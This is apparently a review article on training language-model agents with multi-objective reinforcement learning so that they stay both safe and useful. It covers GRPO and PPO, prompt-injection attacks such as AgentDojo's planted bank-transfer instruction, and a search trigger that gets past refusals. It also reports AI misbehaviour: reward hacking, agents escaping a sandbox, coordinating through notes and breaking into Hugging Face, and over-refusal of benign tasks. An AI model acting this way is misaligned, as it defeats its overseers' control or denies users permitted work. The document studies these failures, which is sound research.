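# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for safety and utility in language-model agents

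## Language-model agents, reinforcement learning and the two objectives

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool (such as a search engine, email client, code interpreter or browser), reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it gives a final answer. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Developers want agents to have both utility, which is success at the task the user legitimately asked for, and safety, which means not producing harmful output and not carrying out an attacker's instructions. Training hard for one can damage the other. Multi-objective reinforcement learning tries to reward both at once.

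### One rollout, step by step

AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that work with data from outside sources, contains a banking task that shows the whole loop. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, give an agent eleven banking tools and the request "Can you please pay the bill 'bill-december-2023.txt' for me?" The request contains neither the amount nor the payee, so the agent cannot finish in one step. A successful attempt runs roughly like this:

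1. The agent starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. It writes a line of reasoning, to the effect that the details must be in the file, and calls the file-reading tool.
3. The software around the model runs the call and adds the file's text to what the model can read: a payee, an account number, a sum.
4. The agent calls the payment tool with those values, and money moves.
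5. The payment tool returns a confirmation, which the software also adds.
6. The agent reports the payment to the user and calls no further tool, which ends the loop.

A rollout is a complete attempt of this kind, including all its reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same request can lead to one rollout that pays the right sum and another that misreads the file. Most systems also cap a rollout's length. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents whose rollouts end when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions. If the model produces neither a valid search nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to think again.

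*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning for chat models as a single-step decision problem, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. An agent instead makes a chain of decisions while seeing only part of the state of its environment, and some of its actions change that state. Paying a bill, for example, changes a bank balance, while reading it only gathers information.

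The source of each input to the loop matters for attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, treat the system prompt and the user's task as trusted and everything that tools return as untrusted. Tool output includes content like the bill, which anyone could have sent.

### How training learns from rollouts

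Training repeats a cycle in which the current policy produces a batch of rollouts, a scoring rule assigns rewards, and an update changes the model's parameters. The reward can be simple. Jin and colleagues rewarded agents only when their final answer exactly matched the reference answer, and the agents still learned to search more often as training went on. Zhang and colleagues give a more general form, with one reward for completing the task and optional smaller ones for progress along the way. Safety can seldom be checked by matching a string, so safety rewards often come from a judge, a language model that scores outputs.

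A raw reward is hard to interpret without an expected reward to compare it with. If the policy always solves a task, full marks on that task are no reason to change the policy. The update therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a rollout (or a single token, the word fragment that the model emits at each step) scored than expected. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for outputs with a negative one. Most of the problems in combining safety and utility concern which rollouts receive a positive advantage and which receive a negative one.

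Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, estimates the advantage with a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward still to come from any point in a rollout. PPO also limits each update. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) take the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and remove the incentive to push it outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, this clipping averaged 0.82, while the same method with no limit averaged −0.39.

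A value model for a language model is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. It is also hard to train, since the reward often arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group itself as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout i is

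$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version every token of the rollout receives this same number. PPO's clipping then applies as before.

Suppose four rollouts attempt the bill and only one pays it correctly, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. (Some software divides by G − 1 inside the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the factors that affect the estimate.) If all four rollouts get the same reward, the numerator is zero for each of them, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to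 avoid dividing by zero. A group in which every rollout obeys an attacker therefore provides as little training signal as a group in which none does. Because advantages are relative to the group, training also reinforces a poor rollout if the others in its group are worse.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts scored alike, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In a group of 64 rollouts, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success gets an advantage of about 7.9, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. The extra weight is useful if the rare rollout shows behaviour that developers hope to spread, but not if it merely fooled the judge. With two kinds of reward, developers must also choose whether to normalise them together or separately.

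Neither PPO nor GRPO is clearly better for agents. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster, but they preferred PPO because it was steadier and did not show the late collapse in reward that they saw with GRPO. In final accuracy, GRPO was slightly ahead on three of the four models they compared, and PPO was well ahead on the fourth.

Clipping limits a single update, but many small updates can still move a policy far. Most set-ups therefore also penalise drift from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' output probabilities become more different. PPO set-ups for language models usually put the penalty into the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss, the quantity that the update minimises. Since the reference model has often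 learned to refuse some harmful requests, the penalty gives that behaviour a little protection, depending on the penalty's weight. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a weight of 0.001 with divergences typically below 100, which kept the penalty under 0.1, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary.

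Unlike chat models, agents need to be trained with a mask that leaves tool-output tokens out of the update. An agent's rollout mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that a tool returned, and an unmasked update would train the model to produce web pages it had only read. As *R1-Searcher* (2025) points out, the model is not meant to generate those documents. Jin and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model using PPO with and without the mask, and average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 and 0.343 respectively. In principle, the mask also helps when an agent is under attack, because an unmasked update on a well-rewarded rollout would make the model more likely to write the attacker's planted text itself. The agent still sees the tool output, which influences every later token, and training changes how the agent responds to it.

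### Two safety problems

The conflict between the two objectives predates agents. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters on separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that a preference model (a network that learns to predict such judgements and supplies the reward) did much worse than chance on one quality when trained mainly on the other. Some of their early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who voiced the slightest displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn, since "I can't answer that" earns a good score on nearly every hostile prompt, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Agents add further difficulties. They act through tools,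 and Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* that a single wrong step with a file or payment tool can be irreversible. Agents also work over many steps, so a series of individually plausible actions can add up to a harmful one, and models that refuse an unsafe request in chat often comply when it arrives as a tool-using task. They also read data that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

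Two different problems follow, and they call for different behaviour.

With a harmful request, the danger comes from the user. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how to track a person's location without consent. A plain chat model refuses, but a search agent may run a harmless search for court cases and then combine what it finds into an informative but unsafe summary. *StepGuard* (2026) tests safeguards for agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of explicitly malicious multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Refusing may be the right outcome for such tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues give their agents a refusal tool that ends the rollout and records a justification. Zhan and colleagues think an agent can often do better than a bare refusal by offering legal context, safer alternatives or a pointer to an authority,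 without operational detail.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent retrieves while carrying out a legitimate request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains an extra line telling the agent to send as much money as possible to another account, which is one of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo's banking environment. The model receives both the request and the file as text, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that it has no formal way to tell instructions from data. If the agent notices the line and stops, the money is safe but the bill is still due. Debenedetti and colleagues do not accept stopping as a defence, because the agent has dropped the user's task. Stopping would also give any attacker an easy way to block the user's work.

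Refusing can therefore be correct in one case and a failure in the other. A reward for stopping at any sign of danger will teach agents to handle malicious users, but also to abandon honest ones.

### How researchers score the two objectives

| Metric | Where it applies | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | harmful requests | share of outputs that a judge labels unsafe | lower |
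| Helpfulness given safety | safe outputs to harmful requests | the judge's average helpfulness score, from 1 to 4 | higher |
| Over-refusal | tasks with a safe way to complete them | how often the agent refuses, stops or avoids a tool anyway | lower |
| Attack success rate | rollouts with an injection | share in which the agent completes the attacker's task | lower |
| Utility under attack | rollouts with an injection | share in which the agent still completes the user's task | higher |
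| Benign utility | rollouts without an attack | share in which the agent completes the user's task | higher |

Zhan and colleagues define the harmful rate and helpfulness given safety as a pair, and each is easy to misread alone. An agent that refuses everything has a harmful rate of zero but scores poorly on helpfulness given safety. That second measure leaves unsafe outputs out of the average, so an agent with a few excellent safe answers and many dangerous ones could still score well on it. Neither measure covers ordinary tasks, so over-refusal needs its own test. AgentHarm tests for it by pairing harmful tasks with benign ones that differ only in intent. Agarwal and colleagues found that Microsoft's open model Phi-4, before their additional training, refused 94% of the harmful tasks and 43% of the benign ones.

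The three injection metrics come from AgentDojo, but He and colleagues define utility under attack more loosely. Debenedetti and colleagues count a rollout only if the agent solves the user's task without any adversarial side effects, whereas He and colleagues require only that it complete the user's task. An agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker passes only the looser test, so the two versions are not interchangeable. AgentDojo uses a program to check the environment after each rollout (for example, whether money moved and to whom) instead of a language-model judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

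A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is not very capable. Among the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. Benign utility helps to distinguish such failures from resistance to the attack.

Two agents scored on several metrics cannot always be ranked. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a policy with a 5% attack success rate and 60% utility under attack dominates one with 10% and 55%. Compared with a policy at 15% and 70%, it is safer but less useful, so neither dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of attainable policies that no other attainable policy dominates. Its shape affects which of these policies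 training on a given mix of rewards can reach.

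## What happens when only one objective is rewarded

Training an agent only for utility tends to make it less cautious, though less uniformly than researchers sometimes claim, while training it only for safety tends to make it less useful. This is largely because of how each reward scores refusals. A refusal earns nothing if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, but it almost always earns the maximum if the reward depends only on whether the output is safe.

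### Training search agents on correct answers

Before applying a method of their own, Zhan and colleagues measured how harmful search agents are without one. They compared four systems:

- a plain model, which answers from memory
- a fixed-retrieval system, which always searches for the user's own words and answers from the results
- an untrained agent, which is the same model with a prompt that lets it search up to three times
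- a trained agent, which is that agent after PPO with a reward for exact-match answers and a small penalty for bad formatting

The systems that search used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The researchers ran the comparison on Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and on Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, which has 8 billion. Because of limited resources, they used PPO to train only the 3B and 7B models. They took 919 harmful requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), 313 from StrongREJECT, and 500 from WildTeaming, whose prompts use jailbreaks (disguises such as role-play that help a request get past a model's refusals). To measure utility, they used 500 questions from TriviaQA, 500 from HotpotQA, which requires combining several Wikipedia paragraphs, and 125 from Bamboogle, a collection of questions that Google answers wrongly. They used an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge the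 responses to harmful requests.

The table gives their results for the 7B Qwen model as percentages averaged over three runs. It also includes an agent they trained on correct answers with GRPO.

| System | Harmful rate, RRB | Harmful rate, StrongREJECT | Harmful rate, WildTeaming | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 | 19.7 | 32.8 |
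| Fixed retrieval | 44.3 | 51.0 | 87.3 | 48.8 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Untrained agent | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Agent trained with PPO | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent trained with GRPO | 23.0 | 20.0 | 78.8 | 54.7 | 39.7 | 41.3 |

On StrongREJECT, the harmful rate rises from 14.3% for the plain model to 27.3% for the untrained agent and 36.3% after PPO, while TriviaQA accuracy rises from 39.2% to 54.9%. Giving the model a search tool and an agent's prompt accounts for 13 points of the 22-point increase in the harmful rate, and training accounts for the other nine. On RRB, training accounts for about three points of the 16-point increase. Training had a larger effect on the 3B model, whose harmful rate on RRB rose from 29.8% to 39.8% as an agent and then to 51.4% after PPO.

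The effect of turning a model into an agent also varied between models. On StrongREJECT, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, the safest of the four, went from 1.9% as a plain model to 11.2% as an agent, while the 14B Qwen model barely changed, going from 8.8% to 7.9%. The WildTeaming jailbreaks already worked on most plain models, which left little room for an agent to do worse.

### How searching might cause the harm

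The utility-only training data held 79,168 question-answer pairs and no set of harmful requests, so the model was never directly rewarded for how it responded to such requests. Any change in those responses must have carried over from the trivia training. Zhan and colleagues propose that this happens through search. Searching raises the model's reward on trivia, so it learns to search more, and it does so on harmful requests too. Some of the extra queries are themselves unsafe, and the results can then lead the model to an unsafe answer, as in the earlier example of the court cases.

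To test this, they used GPT-OSS-20B to judge the agents' search queries and sorted the outputs into three groups: no search, only safe queries, and at least one unsafe query. On RRB and StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful outputs was lowest without a search and highest after an unsafe query. Across all the agents, searching (especially with unsafe queries) correlated with harmful output at r = 0.75. Consistent with this explanation, a larger share of the 7B agent's outputs involved unsafe queries after PPO, and the agent searched more often, on 72.8% of RRB requests and 68.6% of StrongREJECT requests.

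A correlation like this could arise without searches causing any harm, because a model that is willing to help with a particular request will probably write both an unsafe query and an unsafe answer.

Zhan and colleagues partly tested the proposed route by adding two simple filters to the PPO agent. The first skipped any search whose query was unsafe, which lowered the harmful rate from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT and from 32.4% to 30.5% on RRB. This undid somewhat more than half of what PPO had added, which supports the proposed route, but the agent was still about twice as harmful as the plain model. The second filter removed unsafe documents from the search results and lowered the StrongREJECT rate only to 35.2%. The agents therefore seem not to have been mainly copying harm from harmful documents, at least when searching Wikipedia. Zhan and colleagues point out that the open web has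 more toxic and operational material, so their figures may not carry over to agents that browse it.

### The training algorithm matters

Utility-oriented training increased the risk in the PPO runs, as the paper's summary says, but the GRPO result in the table is hard to reconcile with that claim. The GRPO agent, trained on the same objective, was less harmful than the untrained agent on all three sets (20.0% against 27.3% on StrongREJECT) and about as accurate as the PPO agent. It was still more harmful than the plain model on RRB and StrongREJECT. Its safe answers were also less helpful than the untrained agent's, averaging 1.96 out of 4 on StrongREJECT against 2.19, as would be expected if it gave more bare refusals.

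This comparison of the two algorithms is confounded. GRPO training was less stable, so Zhan and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 0.01 and added a term that penalises drops in the likelihood of selected tokens. Because the KL penalty itself gives refusals some protection, we can't tell whether the algorithm or the larger penalty preserved the agent's caution. But the 7B agent gained its accuracy without the additional harm, so the harm was avoidable.

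Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, ranked the algorithms in the opposite order. They used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion to answer questions with search, rewarding exact-match answers in the right format. They then gave the models harmful instructions from four benchmarks. A judge scored how firmly each model refused and how harmless its whole response and each search query were.

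In ordinary use, the trained models refused about as well as the models they started from, with refusal scores of 92.5% and 91.8% for Qwen and 97.1% and 96.2% for Llama. After training, they still tended to turn harmful requests into harmless searches. Asked about money laundering, for example, trained Qwen would look up its legal consequences. Llama did this less consistently, and with web search it still issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

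The difference appeared when the researchers used a minimal trigger that made a model search before it could refuse. The original models often reworded the request into something safer or soon stopped searching. The trained models tended to issue a string of harmful queries, each covering another step of the crime, until they found an answer. Their safety scores were up to 69.6% lower than the original models' for queries and up to 31.8% lower for whole responses. Yang and colleagues describe the trigger as a diagnostic tool that exposes a weakness ordinary tests would miss, and the size of the fall does not measure how often users will encounter harm. They note that deployed products may have further safety layers, which they did not test.

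GRPO lowered the safety of queries more than PPO did in these experiments. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit. A query that copies the user's wording often finds the right answer, and GRPO then reinforces that query along with the rest of the rollout. Zhan and colleagues got conflicting results, so neither algorithm looks safer in general. The conflict may come from differences in the trigger, judge, KL weight or request sets.

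The researchers ran two further experiments on whether training itself caused the loss of safety. In the first, they checked the models at intervals during 200 training steps and found that accuracy on trivia rose while the safety of triggered queries fell. In the second, they looked for a direction in the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that controls how harmful a query is. Shifting the untrained Qwen model's activations along this direction raised the safety score of its queries from 36.1 to 64.5, which suggests that the direction affects behaviour. During training, the models moved towards the harmful end of this direction, finishing more than 2.5 times as far along it as they started. When the researchers added a penalty for this movement to the reward, query safety returned to its original level without a loss of accuracy. The GRPO agent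 of Zhan and colleagues also showed that accuracy did not require the loss of safety.

Correctness rewards can erode another useful kind of refusal, declining to answer a question that has no answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) cites evidence that standard reinforcement fine-tuning can sharply reduce refusals on unanswerable maths problems and increase invented answers. If declining always scores zero and a guess occasionally scores one, guessing has the higher expected reward.

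### When the reward itself is a poor guide

Rewarding correct answers to questions at least rewards something the user wants. Other rewards can rise without the agent doing the job as its designers intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) studies a small version of this problem in five grid games and five text scenarios. The model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash) sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer cares about. It plays several episodes, reviews its plans and rewards, and rewrites its own instructions for the next round. Its weights stay fixed, so this is not reinforcement learning in the sense used so far. In the reward-only condition, the model receives no information about danger.

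The two scores can conflict, as in one game where a box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box straight down gets it permanently stuck in a corner and gives a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35. A short detour gives 43 on both scores. The reward-only agents usually pushed the box into the corner, and one of them wrote a rule for itself against moving away from the goal.

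Gallego's more dramatic example is a boat race in which the agent should travel clockwise round a track. In one run, Claude began with the safe route and earned a visible reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. Both fell to 0 after one round of reflection, then to −5 and −10 after another. Gallego presents this as reward hacking, but the agent gained nothing from it, since the visible reward fell too. A poor inference from a handful of episodes would explain the run equally well. At least one of the three Claude runs stayed on the safe route throughout.

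The rest of the experiment offers little support for the paper's claim that reward-only reflection "actively degrades safety". In the other nine environments, the reward-only Claude agents had hidden scores roughly equal to or better than those of agents with a fixed prompt. In a ticket-handling scenario, closing a ticket without solving the problem earns 3 points and solving it earns 1. Claude with a fixed prompt closed every ticket, for a hidden score of −10, and reward-only reflection raised the median to −1. When unsafe behaviour also lowered the visible reward, as when the agent picked up an item that scrambled its later actions, reflection on reward alone was enough to stop it.

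The set-up also misled the reward-only agents by telling them "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when the environment had detected danger. This makes the condition a poor stand-in for training that simply ignores safety, which would give agents no safety feedback at all.

Evidence from large-scale training comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal research model was mainly responsible and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

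OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes earlier events in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on files the agent could not reach without internet access. After reasoning about the task for a long time, the agent tried and failed to break into Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, to get online. On 12 May, an agent in another training run, which also needed a file it could not reach, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet. The research agents that built a new message board in July had been in training while the first board and the internet access were available.

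In its report's lessons for alignment, OpenAI calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations" and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) summarises the report as finding that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. According to *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026), the company uses the term reward hacking for the agents' search for evaluation answers online. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation which found that agents spent days trying to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats.

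Impossible tasks are a hazard for any reward based only on completion. Every honest rollout fails and gets the same score, so if a single rollout succeeds by breaking a rule, it is the only one with a positive advantage. The attempt on 8 May failed, so it is not an example of this. OpenAI's account is good evidence that unwanted behaviour can develop during training. It doesn't show how the same models would have behaved with a separate reward for safety, because OpenAI was reconstructing an incident, not comparing reward designs.

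### Why a safety-only reward teaches refusal

Suppose a judge gives 1 to a safe response to a harmful request and 0 to an unsafe one. A plain refusal always gets 1. A careful answer that offers legal context or a safer alternative gets 1 only if it contains no unsafe details and the judge scores it as safe.

GRPO turns this small difference in risk into steady pressure to refuse. Suppose that, in a group of eight rollouts, five refuse and three attempt a careful answer, one of which the judge labels unsafe. The rewards have a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. Each of the seven safe rollouts gets an advantage of about +0.38, and the unsafe one gets −2.65, so the two good answers receive the same credit as the refusals. The three attempts have an average advantage of −0.63, so the update moves probability from answering to refusing, even though two of the three answers were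 what developers want.

Under this pressure, the agent eventually refuses in all eight rollouts. Every advantage is then zero, so the safety reward can't move the policy back. Refusing is also quick to learn, as Bai and colleagues suspected with their chat models. If the training data contains no ordinary tasks, nothing in the reward discourages the agent from refusing those too.

Researchers who train agents have had to work against a tendency to refuse too readily. Zhan and colleagues saw hard refusals and less searching when they reduced their reward on harmful requests to a bare safety label. *To Answer or to Abstain* addresses the same problem in search agents that should decline unanswerable questions rather than harmful requests. Its method rewards refusing but also includes a term that encourages the agent to attempt an answer, to avoid what the paper calls "lazy refusal".

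An agent rewarded only for resisting prompt injection can earn the maximum reward by avoiding its tools, because an agent that never opens an email cannot obey an instruction hidden in it. He et al. encountered a related problem, over-defensive reasoning, in their work on injections.

### Safety fine-tuning that stopped an agent from using tools

The clearest measurement of how much one-sided safety training can reduce an agent's utility comes from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The model learns to reproduce example responses. It produces no rollouts and receives no reward, so the arithmetic above does not apply, but the examples can teach it much the same lesson.

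AgentAlign (Zhang et al., 2025) is a dataset of this kind, with 18,749 examples. Some pair a harmful request involving tools with a refusal, and others show an agent carrying out a harmless task. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the whole dataset once and tested it before and after.

| Test | What it measures | Before (%) | After (%) |
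|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | safe behaviour on 400 harmful requests | 44.1 | 91.4 |
| AgentHarm | safe behaviour on 176 explicitly harmful tasks | 60.8 | 100.0 |
| Agent Safety Bench | safe behaviour on 2,000 tasks, many of them borderline | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCL Multi-Turn | success on tasks that need several tool calls | 64.0 | 17.0 |
| API-Bank | correct tool calls | 85.6 | 64.8 |

The model became much safer but lost most of its ability to complete tasks with several tool calls. Sun and colleagues report that it had largely stopped calling tools. This may explain some of the safety gain, since an agent that calls no tools cannot use them to carry out a harmful task. Completing ordinary tasks earlier in the conversation did not restore the model's ability. After twenty such tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 14.0% on BFCL Multi-Turn, and the original scored 65.5%.

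The original AgentAlign paper reported minimal loss of utility. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier evaluation's use of the benign tasks in AgentHarm, which are better suited to detecting over-refusal. BFCL Multi-Turn is more demanding because the agent has to make a series of correct calls in a simulated environment, and the test compares the environment's final state with the correct one. API-Bank similarly checks tool calls and their parameters against reference answers. Even a modest reluctance to call tools, or a few wrong parameters, can make an agent fail these tasks.

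That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one small model and one training run's settings. Sun and colleagues were also testing AgentAlign as an alternative to their own proposal, which is to have an agent complete a few ordinary tasks before it receives any risky request. The AgentAlign dataset includes benign examples, so this was not purely safety training. If anything, that makes the result more worrying, because the benign examples did not protect the model's skill with tools.

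Sun and colleagues produced a similar trade-off without changing any weights. They filled the start of a conversation with up to twenty harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then tested seven models. Safety on SODA reached between 90% and 99%, but Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing no ordinary tasks to refusing 14.8% of them, and it lost about 20 points on API-Bank. The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-30B rarely refused ordinary tasks, but its safety on AgentHarm fell from 63% to 22%. The researchers think the pattern of refusals confused it.

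Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer to new tasks than competence. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both kinds of agent copied their teacher well on the training tasks, but those with a safe teacher copied it considerably less well on unfamiliar tasks. If this holds more widely, adding more safety examples could keep reducing utility without making the agent reliably safe on new tasks.

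### The safety tax

Developers rarely train a model only for safety from the start. They more often train it for utility first, then add a separate stage of safety training. Zhan and colleagues, citing Huang and colleagues (2025), call the utility lost in this second stage a "safety tax".

Safety training that follows utility training can weaken the skills the model learned first. During the utility stage the model learns, for example, when to search and how to fill in the arguments of a tool call. The safety stage then updates the same weights using rewards or examples that concern only harmful requests. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse those requests can also make it more likely to refuse ordinary ones, or make its tool calls less reliable. Since the model attempts no ordinary tasks at this stage, losing these skills never lowers its reward, so training does not correct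 the loss.

A KL penalty offers some protection against losing skills during safety training if its reference is the model from the end of the utility stage. But it discourages every departure from that model, including the safer behaviour that developers want. Its weight is also hard to choose, because the model loses skills if the weight is too small and safety training has little effect if it is too large.

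In the AgentAlign re-test, the Qwen3-4B model could already use tools, and its BFCL Multi-Turn score fell by 47 points after a single pass through the dataset, an unusually large drop.

Safety can also suffer when it is trained first. The models that Zhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained on trivia had already learned to refuse many harmful requests during general instruction training. Training them on correct answers then made them less safe. So the objective trained earlier is at risk unless later training continues to reward it.

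Zhan and colleagues therefore shuffled utility and safety tasks into one training set, following Bai and colleagues. Because both kinds of task appear throughout training, an agent loses reward as soon as it starts refusing ordinary questions or answering dangerous requests. Developers then have to decide how much each reward should count.

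## Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Developers most often decide how much each reward should count by using a weighted sum. They choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for safety, give utility the remaining 1 − w, and train on the single reward

$$R = w \, r_{\text{safety}} + (1 - w) \, r_{\text{utility}}$$

PPO and GRPO need no changes to train on R. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the best policy under R is the one with the highest value of wS + (1 − w)U, where S and U are its average safety and utility over many rollouts. The weight therefore works as an exchange rate. At w = 0.75, one point of safety is worth three points of utility, and this rate stays the same whether the agent is safe half the time or almost always. (Normalising the rewards during training can change the effective weights.)

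### Weights as slopes

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with average safety on the horizontal axis and average utility on the vertical axis. If w is the weight on safety, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a line with slope −w/(1 − w), which is −1 at w = 0.5 and −3 at w = 0.75. Raising the weighted sum moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope. The policy that maximises the weighted sum is the last attainable point the line touches as it moves outward.

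Suppose a developer has three versions of an agent. Safety is the share of rollouts without a harmful act, and utility is the share of tasks completed. The last four columns give each version's weighted scores at different safety weights.

| Policy | Safety | Utility | w = 0.70 | w = 0.72 | w = 0.73 | w = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.813 | 0.825 | **0.831** | **0.848** |
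| Middle | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| Bold | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.830** | **0.828** | 0.827 | 0.824 |

No policy here dominates another, but no weight gives the middle one the highest score. It beats the bold policy only if w is above 0.737 and the cautious policy only if w is below 0.710. On the graph, the straight line joining the cautious and bold policies has a utility of 0.637 at safety 0.90. The middle policy has a utility of 0.62 there, so it lies just below that line, and a line of equal weighted score moving outward always touches one of the other two policies last.

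In the example, every weight up to 0.72 selects the bold policy, which completes 90% of tasks, while a weight of 0.73 selects the cautious one, which completes 40%. A developer who raised the weight in small steps could therefore see no change for many steps and then lose more than half the agent's utility in one.

A weight that works well on average can still reinforce the wrong rollouts. Suppose an unsafe rollout has a safety advantage of −0.5 and, because it completed the task, a utility advantage of +1.2. Adding them gives +0.7, so training makes the unsafe behaviour more likely. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this "advantage priority inversion". They point out that lowering the weight of the less important objective makes inversions rarer but can't rule them out, because the sizes of the advantages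 vary between rollouts.

### Does a weighted sum miss good policies?

The developer could fill the gap in the example by randomising. If the software picks the cautious policy for 54% of rollouts and the bold one for the rest, average safety is 0.903 and average utility is 0.63, which beats the middle policy on both objectives. However, every user gets either an agent that fails at most tasks or one that acts harmfully in a fifth of its rollouts.

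An operator who cares only about total incidents and total tasks completed might accept this, but someone about to give the agent access to their bank account might not. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026), a thesis on multi-objective reinforcement learning, describes the Pareto front as capturing efficient trade-offs only "for certain decision-makers". It develops other sets of solutions, including some based on comparing whole distributions of outcomes.

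Researchers disagree about whether fixed weights miss part of the front. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that fixed weights provably fail to find policies on non-convex parts of the front, which are dents like the one in the example. They argue that the problem is especially serious for language models because a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*.

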